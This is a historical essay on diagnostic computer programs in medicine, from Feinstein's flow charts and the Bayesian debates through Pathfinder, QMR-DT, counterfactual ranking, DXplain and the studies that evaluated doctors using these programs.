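To show how hard charts were to write, Feinstein drew one for a driver approaching a traffic light, allowing for ambulances, police officers and a blocked junction. As a table, it had eleven combinations of conditions, and he needed nine notes to justify it. He wanted people who wrote medical charts to justify every important decision in the same way, with data or accepted principles.

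Tests make mistakes, so a doctor still needs a prior probability to interpret a result. This weakens Feinstein's point about identifying disease, which relied on a suitable test to provide the precise evidence that a probability cannot. He also admitted that almost all the existing medical charts were new and had no evidence of their validity, whereas de Dombal had already tested his Bayesian program on emergency patients, with good results.

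His point about explanation is stronger. Warner's program could not show a doctor how a heart defect produced a murmur, and Gorry turned to specialists partly because tables of probabilities left out such knowledge. But a flow chart without its notes also leaves it out, and Clancey found the same gap in MYCIN's rules. Feinstein was harsher in *The haze of Bayes, the aerial palaces of decision analysis* (1977), where he described doctors as infatuated with mathematical models that they needed to understand for "intellectual self-defense".

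He was arguing against Gorry, Schwartz and Kassirer, among others. In *Decision analysis and clinical judgment*, Schwartz, Gorry and colleagues (1973) had recommended decision analysis because medical schools taught facts and gave little attention to the logic of using them. The philosopher Patrick Suppes took a position between the two sides. In *The Logic of Clinical Judgment*, he gave two good reasons for doctors to resist probability judgments. An experienced doctor may recognise an illness as people recognise a face or a smell, without being able to state the evidence. Even when the evidence is explicit, there may be no rule for calculating its weight, especially when the findings depend on one another.

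Doctors' inability to put what they recognise into words is as much a problem for Feinstein as for the Bayesians, because drawing a flow chart requires stating that knowledge. Suppes still wanted researchers to push Bayesian methods as far as they could. He expected the diagnosis of infections to become nearly automatic, but did not expect the same in psychiatry.

### Probability done badly

Others thought that the artificial intelligence programs had never abandoned probability. Charniak (1983), in *The Bayesian Basis of Common Sense Medical Diagnosis*, called MYCIN and INTERNIST "remarkably Bayesian" in practice, whatever their designers believed. He had set out to explain the limitations of Bayesian statistics, and was horrified to find that the more closely he examined these limitations, the less they mattered.

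If the findings s₁ to sₙ are independent, both in general and among patients with disease d, Bayes' rule becomes a sum of logarithms:

log P(d | s₁ … sₙ) = log P(d) + log [P(s₁ | d) / P(s₁)] + … + log [P(sₙ | d) / P(sₙ)]

Each disease starts with a score based on how common it is and gains or loses points for each finding. Charniak pointed out that this method is very close to INTERNIST's scoring, except that INTERNIST has no starting score. Leaving it out amounts to treating all diseases as equally common, which he called "an obviously bad approximation".

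Suppose one disease affects 1 in 100 patients and another affects 1 in 10,000, and the findings are 20 times as probable in the rare disease. In base-10 logarithms, the common disease starts at -2 and the rare one at -4, and the findings add 1.3 to the rare disease's score relative to the common one's. The common disease still leads by 0.7, so it is five times as likely. A program without priors would choose the rare disease.

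INTERNIST-I did take some account of priors. Its evoking strengths were judgments of how likely a disease was given one finding, so they reflected how common the disease was. But the program added these strengths together, so it counted how common a disease was once for every finding. This helps to explain why its designers found that it favoured common explanations too strongly.

Charniak replied that it is a bad assumption to treat symptoms as independent in the general population, since vomiting and diarrhoea plainly go together, but that the error is the same for every disease and so does not affect the ranking. Assuming independence among patients with one disease can affect the ranking, and he proposed to fix this by adding an intermediate state. For example, hardening of the arteries can make the left side of the heart fail, which causes several lung symptoms at once. If the program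 reasons from the symptoms to the failing heart, and from there to the arteries, one extra figure accounts for many of the dependences between symptoms.

Szolovits and Pauker had used heart murmurs as their example, because a second murmur is not independent of the first. Charniak's medical adviser knew of no natural intermediate state for murmurs, and thought doctors just had to learn how they go together. Charniak concluded that a program could handle them the same way, with a single rule for the combination, as in MYCIN. He added that no scheme, including a scoring system, could handle findings whose dependence had no pattern.

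Charniak's reply answers the charge that Bayesian methods need absurd assumptions, but it does not make rules unnecessary. He accepted that Bayes' rule is not useful for patients with several diseases, and borrowed INTERNIST's partitioning for them. He also advised against basing decisions on the absolute values of the probabilities, because his first assumption distorts them. A doctor deciding whether to treat needs the absolute value, so a program that only ranks diseases correctly has no good way to determine when to stop. Charniak wanted to show what existing programs were already doing, and did not expect his approach to produce better ones.

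### What doctors do with numbers

Even correct probabilities might not influence a doctor. Fieschi and Gouvernet thought that ordinary physicians had trouble interpreting and using numerical advice, and cited the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. In one of the psychologists' best-known experiments, people estimated the probability that a man was an engineer rather than a lawyer. They knew that he came from a group that was 70% engineers or, in another version, 30%. With no other information, they gave those figures as their answer. After reading a description that was useless for telling the professions apart, they ignored the figures and answered 50% in both versions.

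Those people were not doctors, but American clinicians surveyed by Morgan and colleagues made a similar mistake, interpreting a positive test without allowing for how rare the disease was. Doctors' own probability estimates are also erratic. When Cahan and colleagues (2003) described a 58-year-old woman with chest pain, clinicians put the chance of active coronary disease anywhere from 1% to 99%. Each doctor's probabilities for competing diagnoses usually added up to much more than 100%.

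*Why clinicians are natural bayesians* takes the opposite view, that doctors revise a differential diagnosis in a Bayesian way without training in statistics. Both views can be true, because doctors do move a disease up their list when a typical finding appears, but they can do this without knowing how far it should move or where it started.

Albert (1978), in *Decision Theory in Medicine*, describes sensitivity analysis as a partial remedy for unreliable figures. The analyst repeats the calculation with the highest and lowest plausible probabilities. If the best action is the same each time, the exact probability does not matter. This suits a doctor who distrusts numbers, because it gives a definite recommendation and the range of probabilities over which it holds.

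### The 1993 revision

Fifteen years after their comparison, Szolovits and Pauker revised their view of numerical probabilities. They explained that in the 1970s researchers often regarded Bayesian probability as the ideal but thought it impractical. The two had tried to assign a prior probability to every condition in PIP and a conditional probability to every link, but failed because the figures contradicted one another. For example, if a disease affects 10% of patients, and a finding occurs in 80% of those with the disease and 5% of the rest, the finding must occur in 12.5% of all patients. If an expert separately estimates that last figure at 30%, the model is inconsistent, and a large model contains many such conflicts.

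They credited Gregory Cooper and Judea Pearl with the solution, the Bayesian network, which links only the variables that affect each other directly. Most findings and diseases are not directly related, so a correct model may need only a small share of the possible links. In 1978, the only options had seemed to be allowing for every dependence or for none. Geneticists studying inbred families had published equivalent methods in 1975, but computer scientists did not find out until much later.

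This was a large concession, though somebody still has to decide which links to draw, and that requires the kind of structural knowledge the 1978 paper called categorical. Lucas (1995), in *Logic engineering in medicine*, agreed that networks combine structure with uncertainty, but argued that probability theory still cannot express many of the relationships in medical knowledge. He preferred to represent causes, anatomy and types of disease in logic.

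Szolovits and Pauker also kept their view that a program should reason simply about simple cases and go deeper only when it has to. One of their examples was a patient with two diseases, one that raises the level of a salt in the blood and one that lowers it. The level may be normal, but a program that works from lists of findings would be unlikely to associate either disease with a normal result. Treatment often has the same effect, because it is meant to counteract the disease. To handle such patients, a program needs some account of how the body works.

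Ramesh Patil's ABEL, a program for acid and salt disorders, had tried this with five levels of detail, from links between clinical conditions down to biochemistry. It began at the top level and moved down when its explanation did not fit the data. In practice, almost any unexpected finding sent it to the bottom level, where the analysis was slow and took a lot of computation. Szolovits and Pauker had no general answer to how a program should recognise that a case that looks simple is complicated.

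They extended their distinction to treatment, which they had left out in 1978. A doctor can follow a rule to give a clot-dissolving drug after a definite heart attack, but must weigh the benefit against the risk of bleeding when the heart attack is only suspected. They still preferred narrow programs and considered diagnosis across the whole of medicine "just too hard". Broad programs such as QMR could remind a doctor of a forgotten disease, but produced so many irrelevant suggestions that doctors might stop using them.

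They remained optimistic, but wrote that the use of medical artificial intelligence "has remained minuscule". By then they attributed this mainly to the lack of usable electronic records in most hospitals, and little to how the programs reasoned. Without such records, a doctor had to type in the patient's findings again for each program, in a different format and vocabulary every time. They expected this to remain a problem in most places for at least another ten years.

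## Bayesian networks and the problem of several diseases, 1980 to 2020

Many patients, especially older ones, have more than one disease, and the programs of the 1970s dealt with such cases poorly. The early Bayesian programs assumed a single diagnosis, and INTERNIST-I handled two diseases well only when they had few findings in common.

From about 1980, some researchers looked for a categorical rule to choose the best set of diseases. Others returned to probability and found a way to make it practical.

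### The smallest set of diseases

James Reggia, a neurologist and computer scientist, proposed making diagnoses from a chart linking each disease to every finding it may cause. A diagnosis is the smallest set of diseases that together account for all the patient's findings. Szolovits and Pauker thought that Reggia, Raymond Reiter and Johan de Kleer had best solved the problem of multiple diagnoses, at least in this simplified form.

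Suppose a patient has a cough, a fever, breathlessness and swollen ankles. On a simplified chart, pneumonia causes the first three, heart failure causes everything except the fever, flu causes the cough and the fever, and faulty leg veins cause the swelling. No single disease explains all four findings, but three pairs do: pneumonia with heart failure, flu with heart failure, and pneumonia with faulty veins. A rule that favors the fewest diseases does not distinguish between these pairs, so the program needs other information, such as how common each disease is.

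The smallest set is also not always the most likely one. If a disease that affects 1 in 100,000 patients covers every finding, the rule selects it over two unrelated diseases that each affect 1 in 50. But 1 in 2,500 patients would have both by chance, which is 40 times as many.

The search can also be slow, because 500 diseases form 124,750 pairs and more than 20 million sets of three. Thomas Wu shortened the search by first sorting the findings into groups that must each have a common cause, much as Gorry's program had done, and then looking for the cause of each group.

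A more serious weakness is that the chart cannot record findings the patient lacks. A clear chest X-ray is strong evidence against pneumonia, but it leaves the three pairs unchanged. Szolovits and Pauker also pointed out that the method does not clearly distinguish a finding that a doctor looked for and did not find from one that nobody checked.

### Diseases that hide each other

Covering fails when the effects of two diseases cancel out. Severe diarrhoea makes the blood more acidic because the body loses bicarbonate, and repeated vomiting makes it less acidic because the body loses stomach acid. A patient with both can have normal blood acidity, so there is no abnormal finding to cover.

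Patil's ABEL could handle a patient with two disorders. Its lowest level represented measured quantities, so it could add up the effects of both disorders and compare the total with the laboratory results.

The program went straight to the lowest level after almost any unexpected finding, which was tolerable only because it covered such a narrow field. A deeper difficulty was that a disagreement between the prediction and the data did not by itself show whether the patient had a second disease or the first diagnosis was wrong. Few other fields of medicine could have supported such a program, because nobody understood their mechanisms well enough. Even where good models existed, as for the circulation of the blood, they needed more detailed data than doctors could collect from a patient.

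### Leaving out most of the links

Judea Pearl, a computer scientist at UCLA, and Gregory Cooper, then at Stanford, developed the Bayesian network in the early 1980s. It is a graph of variables with a link from each variable to the ones it directly affects, and a probability table for each variable.

One of Cooper's examples, which Szolovits uses to explain the method, has five yes-or-no variables. Cancer that has spread (A) can raise the calcium in the blood (B) and can cause a brain tumour (C). Either of these can lead to coma (D), and the tumour can also cause headaches (E). The probability of any combination is the product of one figure from each table:

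P(A, B, C, D, E) = P(A) × P(C | A) × P(B | A) × P(E | C) × P(D | B, C)

A table of all the combinations of five variables needs 31 probabilities. The network needs 11: one for cancer, two each for calcium, tumour and headaches, and four for coma, which has two direct causes. For 100 variables, a full table would need more than a million trillion trillion probabilities, while a network in which no variable has more than three direct causes would need at most 800.

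Each missing link in a Bayesian network is a medical claim. If calcium and headaches are not linked, the claim is that once a doctor knows whether the patient has a brain tumour, the calcium level does not change the probability of headaches. The simple Bayesian programs made this kind of claim about every pair of findings, whereas a specialist building a network can limit it to the pairs for which it is true.

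To find a probability when some variables are unknown, the program adds up the probabilities of all their possible combinations. For the chance that the patient has cancer but no headaches, it adds up eight combinations of calcium, tumour and coma. Szolovits counts 32 multiplications if the program does this naively and nine if it arranges the sum well. In a large network, a good arrangement can save an enormous amount of computation.

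The calculation is fast when there is only one path between any two variables. In Cooper's network there are two paths from cancer to coma, and a program that only passes updates from neighbour to neighbour may count the same evidence twice. Exact calculation in networks with many such loops is NP-hard, which means that a fast method for all of them would also give fast methods for many other problems that have none so far. Programs can instead estimate the answer by sampling, which means generating thousands of imaginary patients from the tables and counting how many of those who match the real patient have the disease. The estimate can take a long time to become accurate.

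### When two diseases cause one finding

A network can represent several diseases by giving each its own yes-or-no variable. But a finding with ten possible causes then needs a probability for each of the 1,024 combinations of those causes, and no specialist could supply them all.

The usual solution is an assumption called noisy-OR. Each disease that is present has its own chance of causing the finding, independently of the others, and the finding is absent only if all of them fail to cause it. If the diseases that are present would cause it with probabilities c₁ to cₙ, then

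P(finding) = 1 − (1 − c₁) × (1 − c₂) × … × (1 − cₙ)

A finding with ten possible causes now needs ten probabilities instead of 1,024. If one disease causes a finding with probability 0.8 and another with probability 0.5, a patient with both has the finding with probability 1 − 0.2 × 0.5, or 0.9.

Suppose each disease has a prior probability of 10%. The finding raises the probability of the first disease to 64% and of the second to 43%. If a test then confirms the second disease, the probability of the first falls to 17%, because the finding no longer needs another explanation. This effect is called explaining away. The probability of the first disease stays above 10% because the patient may have both. INTERNIST-I, by contrast, removed a finding entirely once an accepted disease could explain it.

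Rules like MYCIN's cannot lower the belief in one disease when another explains the same finding. Heckerman, Horvitz and Nathwani (1992), in *Toward Normative Expert Systems*, give the example of a rule that peritonitis, an inflammation of the lining of the abdomen, suggests appendicitis. If the patient also has vaginal bleeding, a ruptured pregnancy outside the womb becomes more likely, and so does peritonitis. The rule then raises the belief in appendicitis, which should fall because the ruptured pregnancy would account for the peritonitis.

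Each figure in a noisy-OR table is the probability that the disease causes the finding when nothing else does. This is easy to confuse with the share of patients with the disease who have the finding, which is usually higher because some of them have it for another reason. Models also usually include a "leak", the chance that something outside the model causes the finding. With a leak of 5% in the example above, the finding raises the probability of the first disease to 48% instead of 64%.

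Noisy-OR also assumes that adding a disease never makes a finding less likely. It therefore cannot represent a patient whose vomiting hides the effect of diarrhoea on the blood, a kind of case that ABEL could handle.

### Pathfinder

The most thoroughly documented early diagnostic network was Pathfinder, which David Heckerman and Eric Horvitz at Stanford began in 1983 with the pathologist Bharat Nathwani of the University of Southern California. It helped general pathologists diagnose lymph node diseases from tissue under a microscope, a task they find difficult. In one study of almost 9,000 malignant lymphomas, experts changed general pathologists' diagnoses of certain diseases in as many as 65% of cases.

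Pathfinder covered more than 60 diseases and over 130 features, about 100 of them visible under the microscope. It did not need to deal with several diseases at once, because two diseases hardly ever occupy the same part of a lymph node. The difficulty was that some features depend on each other. In some diseases, for example, a node with many follicles (round clusters of cells) is much more likely to have damaged channels between them.

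The team first tried a rule-based program, which asked its questions in a fixed order. Many of the questions did nothing to separate the diseases still under consideration, which frustrated Nathwani. The team also considered fuzzy logic, which is meant to handle vague words such as "rare". But one expert called a certain type of cell rare if there were one to five in a given area, while another allowed up to ten. The four experts on the project settled on exact definitions instead.

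The next version used a scheme from the Dempster–Shafer theory of evidence, in which some belief can remain uncommitted to any hypothesis. The programmers then replaced this scheme with Bayes' rule, assuming independence, without telling Nathwani. After a few cases he asked what they had done to the program and called it "fantastic".

Heckerman's 1988 conference paper, *An Empirical Comparison of Three Inference Methods*, tested this more formally. A resident entered the features of 26 difficult cases, and three methods calculated disease probabilities from the same set of figures. Nathwani made his own diagnosis from each list of features. In the 24 usable cases, simple Bayes agreed with him 17 times, the Dempster–Shafer scheme 12 times, and a method closely related to MYCIN's certainty factors 17 times. He rated this last method's probabilities lower than those from simple Bayes, but the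 choice between the two made no difference to the final diagnoses.

In the other two cases, simple Bayes had given every disease a probability of zero. If an expert says that a feature never occurs in a disease, any case with that feature gets a probability of zero for that disease, whatever the other evidence. *Studies of Pathfinder Diagnostic Performance*, a set of Stanford teaching notes, reports that incorrect zeros led to misdiagnosis in 10% of cases. Nathwani had said that certain clusters of cells never occurred in most of the diseases, but while testing the program he found small numbers of them where he had expected none. He then watched for them in his daily work for a year before giving new figures.

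### Getting 74,854 probabilities from one expert

Nathwani could not draw the full network directly, because he was not comfortable judging which of more than 100 features were independent across 60 diseases. Heckerman therefore divided the task (Heckerman, Horvitz and Nathwani, 1989, *Update on the Pathfinder Project*). Nathwani first linked pairs of diseases that pathologists often confuse, such as two types of Hodgkin's disease, a cancer of the lymph system. For each pair he drew a small network containing only the features that help to tell the two diseases apart, of which there were three for the Hodgkin's pair. A program then merged the small networks into a large one, and Heckerman showed that under certain conditions the result is valid for the whole field.

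Heckerman also let Nathwani group the diseases in which a feature was equally likely and give a single probability for each group. *An Evaluation of the Diagnostic Accuracy of Pathfinder* (Heckerman and Nathwani, 1991) compares the work required with that for the earlier version, which assumed independence.

| | Simple version | Full network |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities the program used | 16,620 | 74,854 |
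| Probabilities the expert supplied | 16,620 | 13,736 |
| Time to build the network | none | 35 hours |
| Time to supply the probabilities | 40 hours | 39 hours |

The full network used more than four times as many probabilities but needed fewer from the expert, Nathwani. He gave about one every ten seconds, so few can have involved much thought or a search of the literature. In 1978, Szolovits and Pauker had argued that allowing for every dependence would take vast numbers of probabilities even for a small diagnostic problem. Pathfinder handled a large problem, though still with one organ and one expert, by including only the dependences that Nathwani considered important.

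To test the two versions, a pathologist who did not specialise in lymph nodes entered features from 53 cases that other hospitals had referred to Nathwani. Without knowing which version he was rating, Nathwani gave the full network's probabilities an average of 8.9 out of 10 and the simple version's 8.0. The diagnosis with the highest expected utility for the patient matched Nathwani's in 50 cases for the full network and 47 for the simple version.

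Heckerman and Nathwani then estimated how much the errors mattered. For each possible misdiagnosis, Nathwani imagined himself as the patient and gave the risk of immediate death he would accept to be healthy again. On this scale, the simple version's errors were as bad for the average patient as a 340-in-a-million chance of death, and the full network's were as bad as a 16-in-a-million chance. At the rate Nathwani said he would pay to avoid small risks, the difference was worth about $6,000 a case. The estimate depends on a handful of cases, since neither version made a harmful error in most of them, and the difference was not statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

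The network's links were only part of the reason for the improvement. The full network did clearly better in 12 cases, and in three of these the pathologist had entered features that depended on each other. In five others the links helped indirectly, because Nathwani gave better estimates when he could first say what type a cell was and then how likely it was to have a certain colour, instead of averaging over the types in his head. In two cases, he had learned more since the first version.

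Heckerman and Nathwani concluded that the program was at least as accurate as its expert. The test does not show this, because they had defined the right answer as Nathwani's own opinion, based on the same list of features. They did not use the patient's true disease because the non-specialist missed or misread features under the microscope, and in an earlier study those errors had hidden any difference between the two versions. But a general pathologist using Pathfinder would make the same errors, so its real accuracy must have been lower than its agreement with Nathwani suggests.

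### How Pathfinder explained itself

Pathfinder used Gorry's approach to choosing questions. It calculated how much observing each feature would be worth if the pathologist had to make a diagnosis immediately afterwards, and recommended the most valuable one. In one sample consultation, the two leading diagnoses were a harmless overgrowth of follicles and early AIDS, and the program recommended looking for a certain type of cell. If the pathologist asked why, it drew a bar for each possible answer, showing how far that answer would shift the balance between the two diseases, and gave the cost of looking. The chart showed that finding the cells would strongly favour AIDS, but it did not explain why AIDS produces them. Clancey had found the same omission in MYCIN's explanations.

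The mathematically best questions were not always easy to follow. Early versions of Pathfinder treated every disease separately, and pathologists found the questioning confusing because they thought first about groups of similar diseases. The team let users choose how to group the diseases and then work from broad groups to finer ones. Szolovits and Pauker had made a similar complaint about the shifting questions of the 1970s programs, and better probabilities had not solved the problem.

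From 1988 the American Society of Clinical Pathologists sold a version called Intellipath, with a videodisc of images to help users recognise features. About 200 pathologists were using it in 1992.

### Rebuilding INTERNIST-I

Unlike Pathfinder, QMR-DT (for "decision-theoretic") allowed for several diseases at once, but it did not deal with dependence between findings as Pathfinder had. It was a probabilistic version of QMR, the successor of INTERNIST-I. By then QMR covered about 600 diseases and 4,000 findings. Heckerman and Randolph Miller had shown that QMR's scoring was equivalent to multiplying likelihood ratios under strong assumptions of independence, so replacing the scores with explicit probabilities seemed natural.

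A Stanford team turned QMR's disease profiles into a two-layer network, with diseases above findings, and used noisy-OR to combine the causes of each finding. The team converted QMR's frequencies into the probabilities that a disease causes a finding, and used its import scores, which measure how much a finding needs explaining, to help set the leak probabilities. The prior probabilities, which INTERNIST-I had lacked, came from national statistics on hospital patients.

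In 1991 the team reported that QMR-DT did about as well as QMR on teaching cases from *Scientific American Medicine*. This modest result is not surprising, since both programs used the same medical knowledge. QMR-DT also assumed that diseases occur independently, so it left out the links between diseases that INTERNIST-I had used. For example, those links raised the score of a complication of liver disease once INTERNIST-I had accepted the liver disease.

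Exact calculation was the other difficulty. Absent findings are easy to handle, because every disease that is present must have failed to cause them, and the program can update each disease separately. A finding that is present means only that at least one disease caused it, so the probabilities of its possible causes depend on one another. Heckerman's exact method for such networks therefore has to add up a term for every subset of the findings that are present. Ten findings need 1,024 terms and twenty need about a million. The woman in INTERNIST-I's published consultation had 50, which would need more than a thousand trillion. QMR-DT instead estimated the probabilities by sampling.

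### Is diagnosis a decision?

In 1995 Diamond and colleagues criticised Pathfinder's whole approach in *Are Normative Expert Systems Appropriate for Diagnostic Pathology?* They argued that diagnosis means solving a problem, whereas probability is better suited to choosing a treatment. They added that Bayesian systems typically put the correct diagnosis first only 60% to 70% of the time, partly because the systems do not use knowledge as an expert does. The critics knew Pathfinder well, since Doyen Nguyen was the pathologist who had entered the features in the test on 53 cases and Larry Diamond had assisted with the evaluation.

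Heckerman and Nathwani had themselves noticed that expert pathologists usually see many features at once and reach a diagnosis immediately. When asked which features they saw, the pathologists mostly list the ones that confirm the diagnosis. This differs greatly from starting with a prior and updating it one feature at a time.

Heckerman and colleagues had already given the main reply in their 1992 paper. A diagnosis follows by logic if the evidence leaves only one possible disease, but if two remain, naming one is a decision that affects what happens to the patient. Suppose a patient has a 90% chance of glandular fever and a 10% chance of Hodgkin's disease. Treating Hodgkin's disease early cures about 90% of patients, and waiting until it causes major symptoms can reduce that to less than 20%. But the treatment is harsh and often makes patients sterile. A pathologist who reports "glandular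 fever" has in effect accepted the risk of waiting on the patient's behalf.

They also did not think a program should necessarily imitate experts, since experts make mistakes with probabilities, such as forgetting how rare a disease is. The disagreement is partly about who should make the decision. Heckerman and colleagues found that Pathfinder's choice of diagnosis changed with the patient's preferences, so they had it give the probabilities and suggest what to look at next, without recommending a diagnosis. Diamond and colleagues could accept much of this, since it leaves the choice to those who treat the patient.

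Accuracy depends so heavily on the cases that the figure of 60% to 70% is not enough to judge Bayesian programs. It would be evidence against them if a program that reasoned like an expert had done better on the same patients.

### Ranking diseases by what they cause

In *Improving the accuracy of medical diagnosis with causal machine learning* (2020), Richens, Lee and Johri, researchers at the British symptom-checker company Babylon Health, questioned ranking diseases by probability. They argued that a doctor wants to know which disease is causing the symptoms, and the most probable disease may not be. They give the example of an elderly smoker with chest pain, nausea and fatigue. Emphysema, a lung disease common among smokers, is quite likely in such a patient but probably isn't causing these symptoms. Angina, pain from a poor blood supply to the heart, is a better diagnosis.

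They proposed ranking diseases by a counterfactual question, that is, what would have happened if something had been different. Their first measure, "expected disablement", is the number of the patient's symptoms expected to disappear if a doctor could cure that disease and nothing else. Their second, "expected sufficiency", is the number expected to remain if every other cause were gone. A disease that cannot cause any of the symptoms scores zero on both. One that explains more symptoms scores higher, an idea also behind Reggia's smallest set.

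The most probable disease is not always the most likely cause of a symptom. Suppose 40% of elderly smokers have emphysema and 10% have angina. Emphysema causes chest pain in 2% of those who have it, angina does so in 80%, and other causes produce chest pain in 20% of all elderly smokers. For a smoker with chest pain, Bayes' rule ranks emphysema first, with a probability of 41% against 31% for angina. But curing emphysema would remove the pain in only 2% of these patients, compared with 24% for angina.

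With a single symptom and a noisy-OR network, expected disablement equals MYCIN's original measure of belief, the share of the remaining doubt that a finding removes. Chest pain raises the probability of angina from 10% to 31%, which removes 24% of the doubt, and barely changes the probability of emphysema. Adams had criticised certainty factors for ranking diseases by how much the evidence changed their probability. That is a fault if the aim is to find out which diseases the patient has, which requires the posterior probability, but it is useful if the aim is to relieve the pain, which requires knowing its cause.

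Richens and colleagues compared the two rankings on 1,671 written cases, using the same network of links from risk factors to diseases and from diseases to symptoms. They also gave cases to 44 doctors.

| | Average accuracy | Place among the 44 doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 71.40% | – |
| Ranking by posterior probability | 72.52% | top 48% |
| Counterfactual ranking | 77.26% | top 25% |

The tables in the *Author Correction* (2021) compare the two rankings. On average, the true disease was in position 3.81 with the ordinary ranking and 3.16 with the counterfactual one. The counterfactual ranking put the true disease higher in 412 cases, lower in 31, and in the same position in the other 1,228. The improvement was greatest for rare diseases, with a higher position in 33% of cases of very rare diseases and 15% of cases of very common ones.

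Because only the ranking changed, the gain cannot have come from better medical knowledge, and anybody could apply the method to a suitable existing network without rebuilding it. The comparison with doctors is weaker evidence because the doctors worked from written cases. Somebody had already selected and described the symptoms, and the doctors could not examine a patient or notice anything the case left out. The paper originally declared no competing interests, but the correction disclosed that all three authors worked for Babylon. The company also released the data and code, so others could check the calculations.

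## Diagnostic programs offered to doctors and patients, 1984 to 2022

INTERNIST-I could not have reached many doctors, because it ran on a research computer at Stanford that only projects with a federal grant could use, and a consultation took 60 to 90 minutes (Miller 2010, *A History of the INTERNIST-1 and Quick Medical Reference (QMR) Computer-Assisted Diagnosis*). In the 1980s, personal computers and dial-up networks made it possible to offer such programs to ordinary doctors. By the early 1990s, American internists could choose among DXplain, QMR, Iliad and Meditel. Researchers call these programs diagnostic decision support systems because they suggest possible diagnoses for a particular patient and leave the decision to the doctor.

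### How DXplain ranks diseases

Octo Barnett, who with Gorry had presented sequential diagnosis to doctors in 1968, led the Massachusetts General Hospital laboratory that began developing DXplain in 1984. The first version, in 1986, covered about 500 diseases. A year later doctors around the country could dial in to a version with about 2,000, and since 1996 they have used it on the web. It now covers more than 2,400 diseases and 5,000 findings.

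DXplain has a profile for each disease, with 53 findings on average. As in INTERNIST-I, each finding has a frequency, an evoking strength and a measure of how much it needs explaining, though DXplain scores the first two from one to nine. Massachusetts General Hospital's *Using decision support to help explain clinical manifestations of disease* lists two more numbers for the disease itself. One places its prevalence in one of four rough classes, from very common to very rare. The other measures the harm of not considering the disease if the patient has it.

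DXplain's four prevalence classes partly address Charniak's complaint that INTERNIST had no starting score for how common a disease is. The classes are crude, since one disease may be ten thousand times as common as another. But DXplain lists common and rare diseases separately, so it does not need an exact rule for how far a good match should offset a disease's rarity. The doctor can read the common list first and turn to the rare one if nothing fits.

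DXplain's harm score separates the probability of a disease from the danger of missing it. MYCIN's rule for burned patients had combined the two in one number. Edward Hoffer, one of DXplain's architects, told Proto (2015), the hospital's magazine, that the program ranks the more life-threatening disease first when two diseases have close scores. In a patient with chest pain, for example, a heart attack would then come before a strained muscle.

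The hospital describes the method as a modified form of Bayesian logic, but the numbers are mostly editors' judgments. Hoffer and the paediatrician Mitchell Feldman scan over 100 journals and turn words such as "often" and "seldom" into numbers. They ask specialists when the literature gives no answer. Hoffer said very little published research helps with diagnosis. He wanted the four articles on pancreatic cancer, out of 200,000, in which a major hospital reviewed its last 200 patients.

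For each disease on its list, DXplain shows which of the patient's findings support it, which would be unusual, and what else the doctor could usefully find out. It can also display a description of the disease, with its causes and up to ten references. This lets a doctor check a suggestion quickly. The description and references explain why a disease produces a finding, but the ranking does not use those explanations. The program is still in use. In a 2025 test on 36 cases, DXplain listed the right diagnosis somewhat more often than two language models, according to Mass General Brigham's *Traditional Diagnostic Decision Support Systems Outperform Generative AI for Diagnosing Disease*.

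### QMR and the "Greek oracle"

QMR (Quick Medical Reference) kept INTERNIST-I's knowledge base but dropped its long consultation. Miller and Fred Masarie, a doctor who had left surgical training to work on the program, explained why in a two-page editorial, *The Demise of the "Greek Oracle" Model for Medical Diagnostic Systems* (1990). They blamed the poor acceptance of diagnostic programs partly on an over-ambitious model of what the programs should do. In this "Greek oracle" model, which their own INTERNIST-I had followed, the doctor enters all the facts about a patient, waits, and receives a diagnosis.

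Miller and Masarie's main objection was that the model wastes what the doctor knows. Miller recalls the team realising that few clinicians lose all their diagnostic ability in a difficult case. Most need help with one part of the diagnosis, such as which diseases could explain an unusual pair of findings. The doctor has also met the patient and heard how the illness developed, and a list of standard terms leaves out much of this. Miller and Masarie therefore wanted a tool that the doctor directs.

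QMR worked at three levels. At the simplest, it was an electronic textbook that a doctor could search for the findings in a disease or for similar diseases. At the second level, it combined a few findings to suggest diagnoses. Given a fever, a particular heart murmur, a slightly enlarged spleen and mild anaemia, it ranked 135 possibilities, with a bacterial infection of the heart's lining at the top. A doctor could also enter a diagnosis and have QMR list the findings it explained, the expected findings that were missing, and the best ones to check next. Users of INTERNIST-I had asked Pople for a similar feature. The third level was a full case analysis like INTERNIST-I's.

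A tool like QMR depends on the doctor asking the right question. A doctor who has settled too early on the wrong disease may look it up in QMR and find plenty of support for it. An oracle that took in all the findings might have ranked another disease first. Miller and Masarie's model helps doctors who know they are stuck more than those who are wrong without suspecting it.

It also changed what counts as a fair test. If a program is meant to help doctors, its accuracy on its own matters less than whether doctors do better with it than without it. Charles Friedman, who studied such programs, later based the "fundamental theorem" of his field on this comparison.

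### Four programs on 105 cases

The largest comparison of the programs, *Performance of four computer-based diagnostic systems* (Berner, Webster and colleagues, 1994), still tested them on their own. It covered DXplain, Iliad, Meditel and QMR. Ten expert clinicians wrote summaries of 105 difficult real cases and agreed on a list of reasonable diagnoses for each. The researchers then entered each case into each program in that program's vocabulary.

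The programs listed the correct diagnosis in 52% to 71% of the cases, and none of them was best on every measure. On average, the experts considered 19% to 37% of a program's suggestions relevant. The programs also missed more than half of the diagnoses on the experts' own lists. But each program suggested about two diagnoses per case that the experts had not thought of and judged relevant.

This last result is the best evidence that such programs can help, because the specialists were working carefully on paper, and a busy doctor would probably overlook more. Berner and colleagues concluded that the programs suit doctors who can pick out the relevant suggestions and ignore the rest. The journal's editor, Kassirer (1994), was less impressed and gave the programs a grade of C in *A Report Card on Computer-Assisted Diagnosis*.

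### Doctors before and after a consultation

In *Enhancement of clinicians' diagnostic reasoning by computer-based consultation*, Friedman, Elstein, Wolf and their colleagues (1999) reported the kind of test that Miller's argument implied was needed. They recruited 216 people at three university hospitals that had developed neither QMR nor Iliad, with equal numbers of internal medicine faculty, senior residents and final-year medical students. After training, each person worked through nine difficult cases from a set of 36 based on real patients. For each case, participants listed their diagnoses, consulted one of the two programs, and then listed their diagnoses again.

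The correct diagnosis was on 39.5% of the lists before the consultation and 45.4% afterwards. The net gain of about six percentage points resulted from larger changes in both directions, as the number of consultations in each group shows.

| | Correct diagnosis listed afterwards | Not listed afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Listed before | 647 | 117 |
| Not listed before | 232 | 939 |

Students gained the most from consulting the program. Across all users, people who began a consultation without the right diagnosis found it one time in five. Those who began with it dropped it about one time in seven, presumably because they replaced it with a plausible alternative from the program's list. In almost half of all consultations, people lacked the right diagnosis both before and after.

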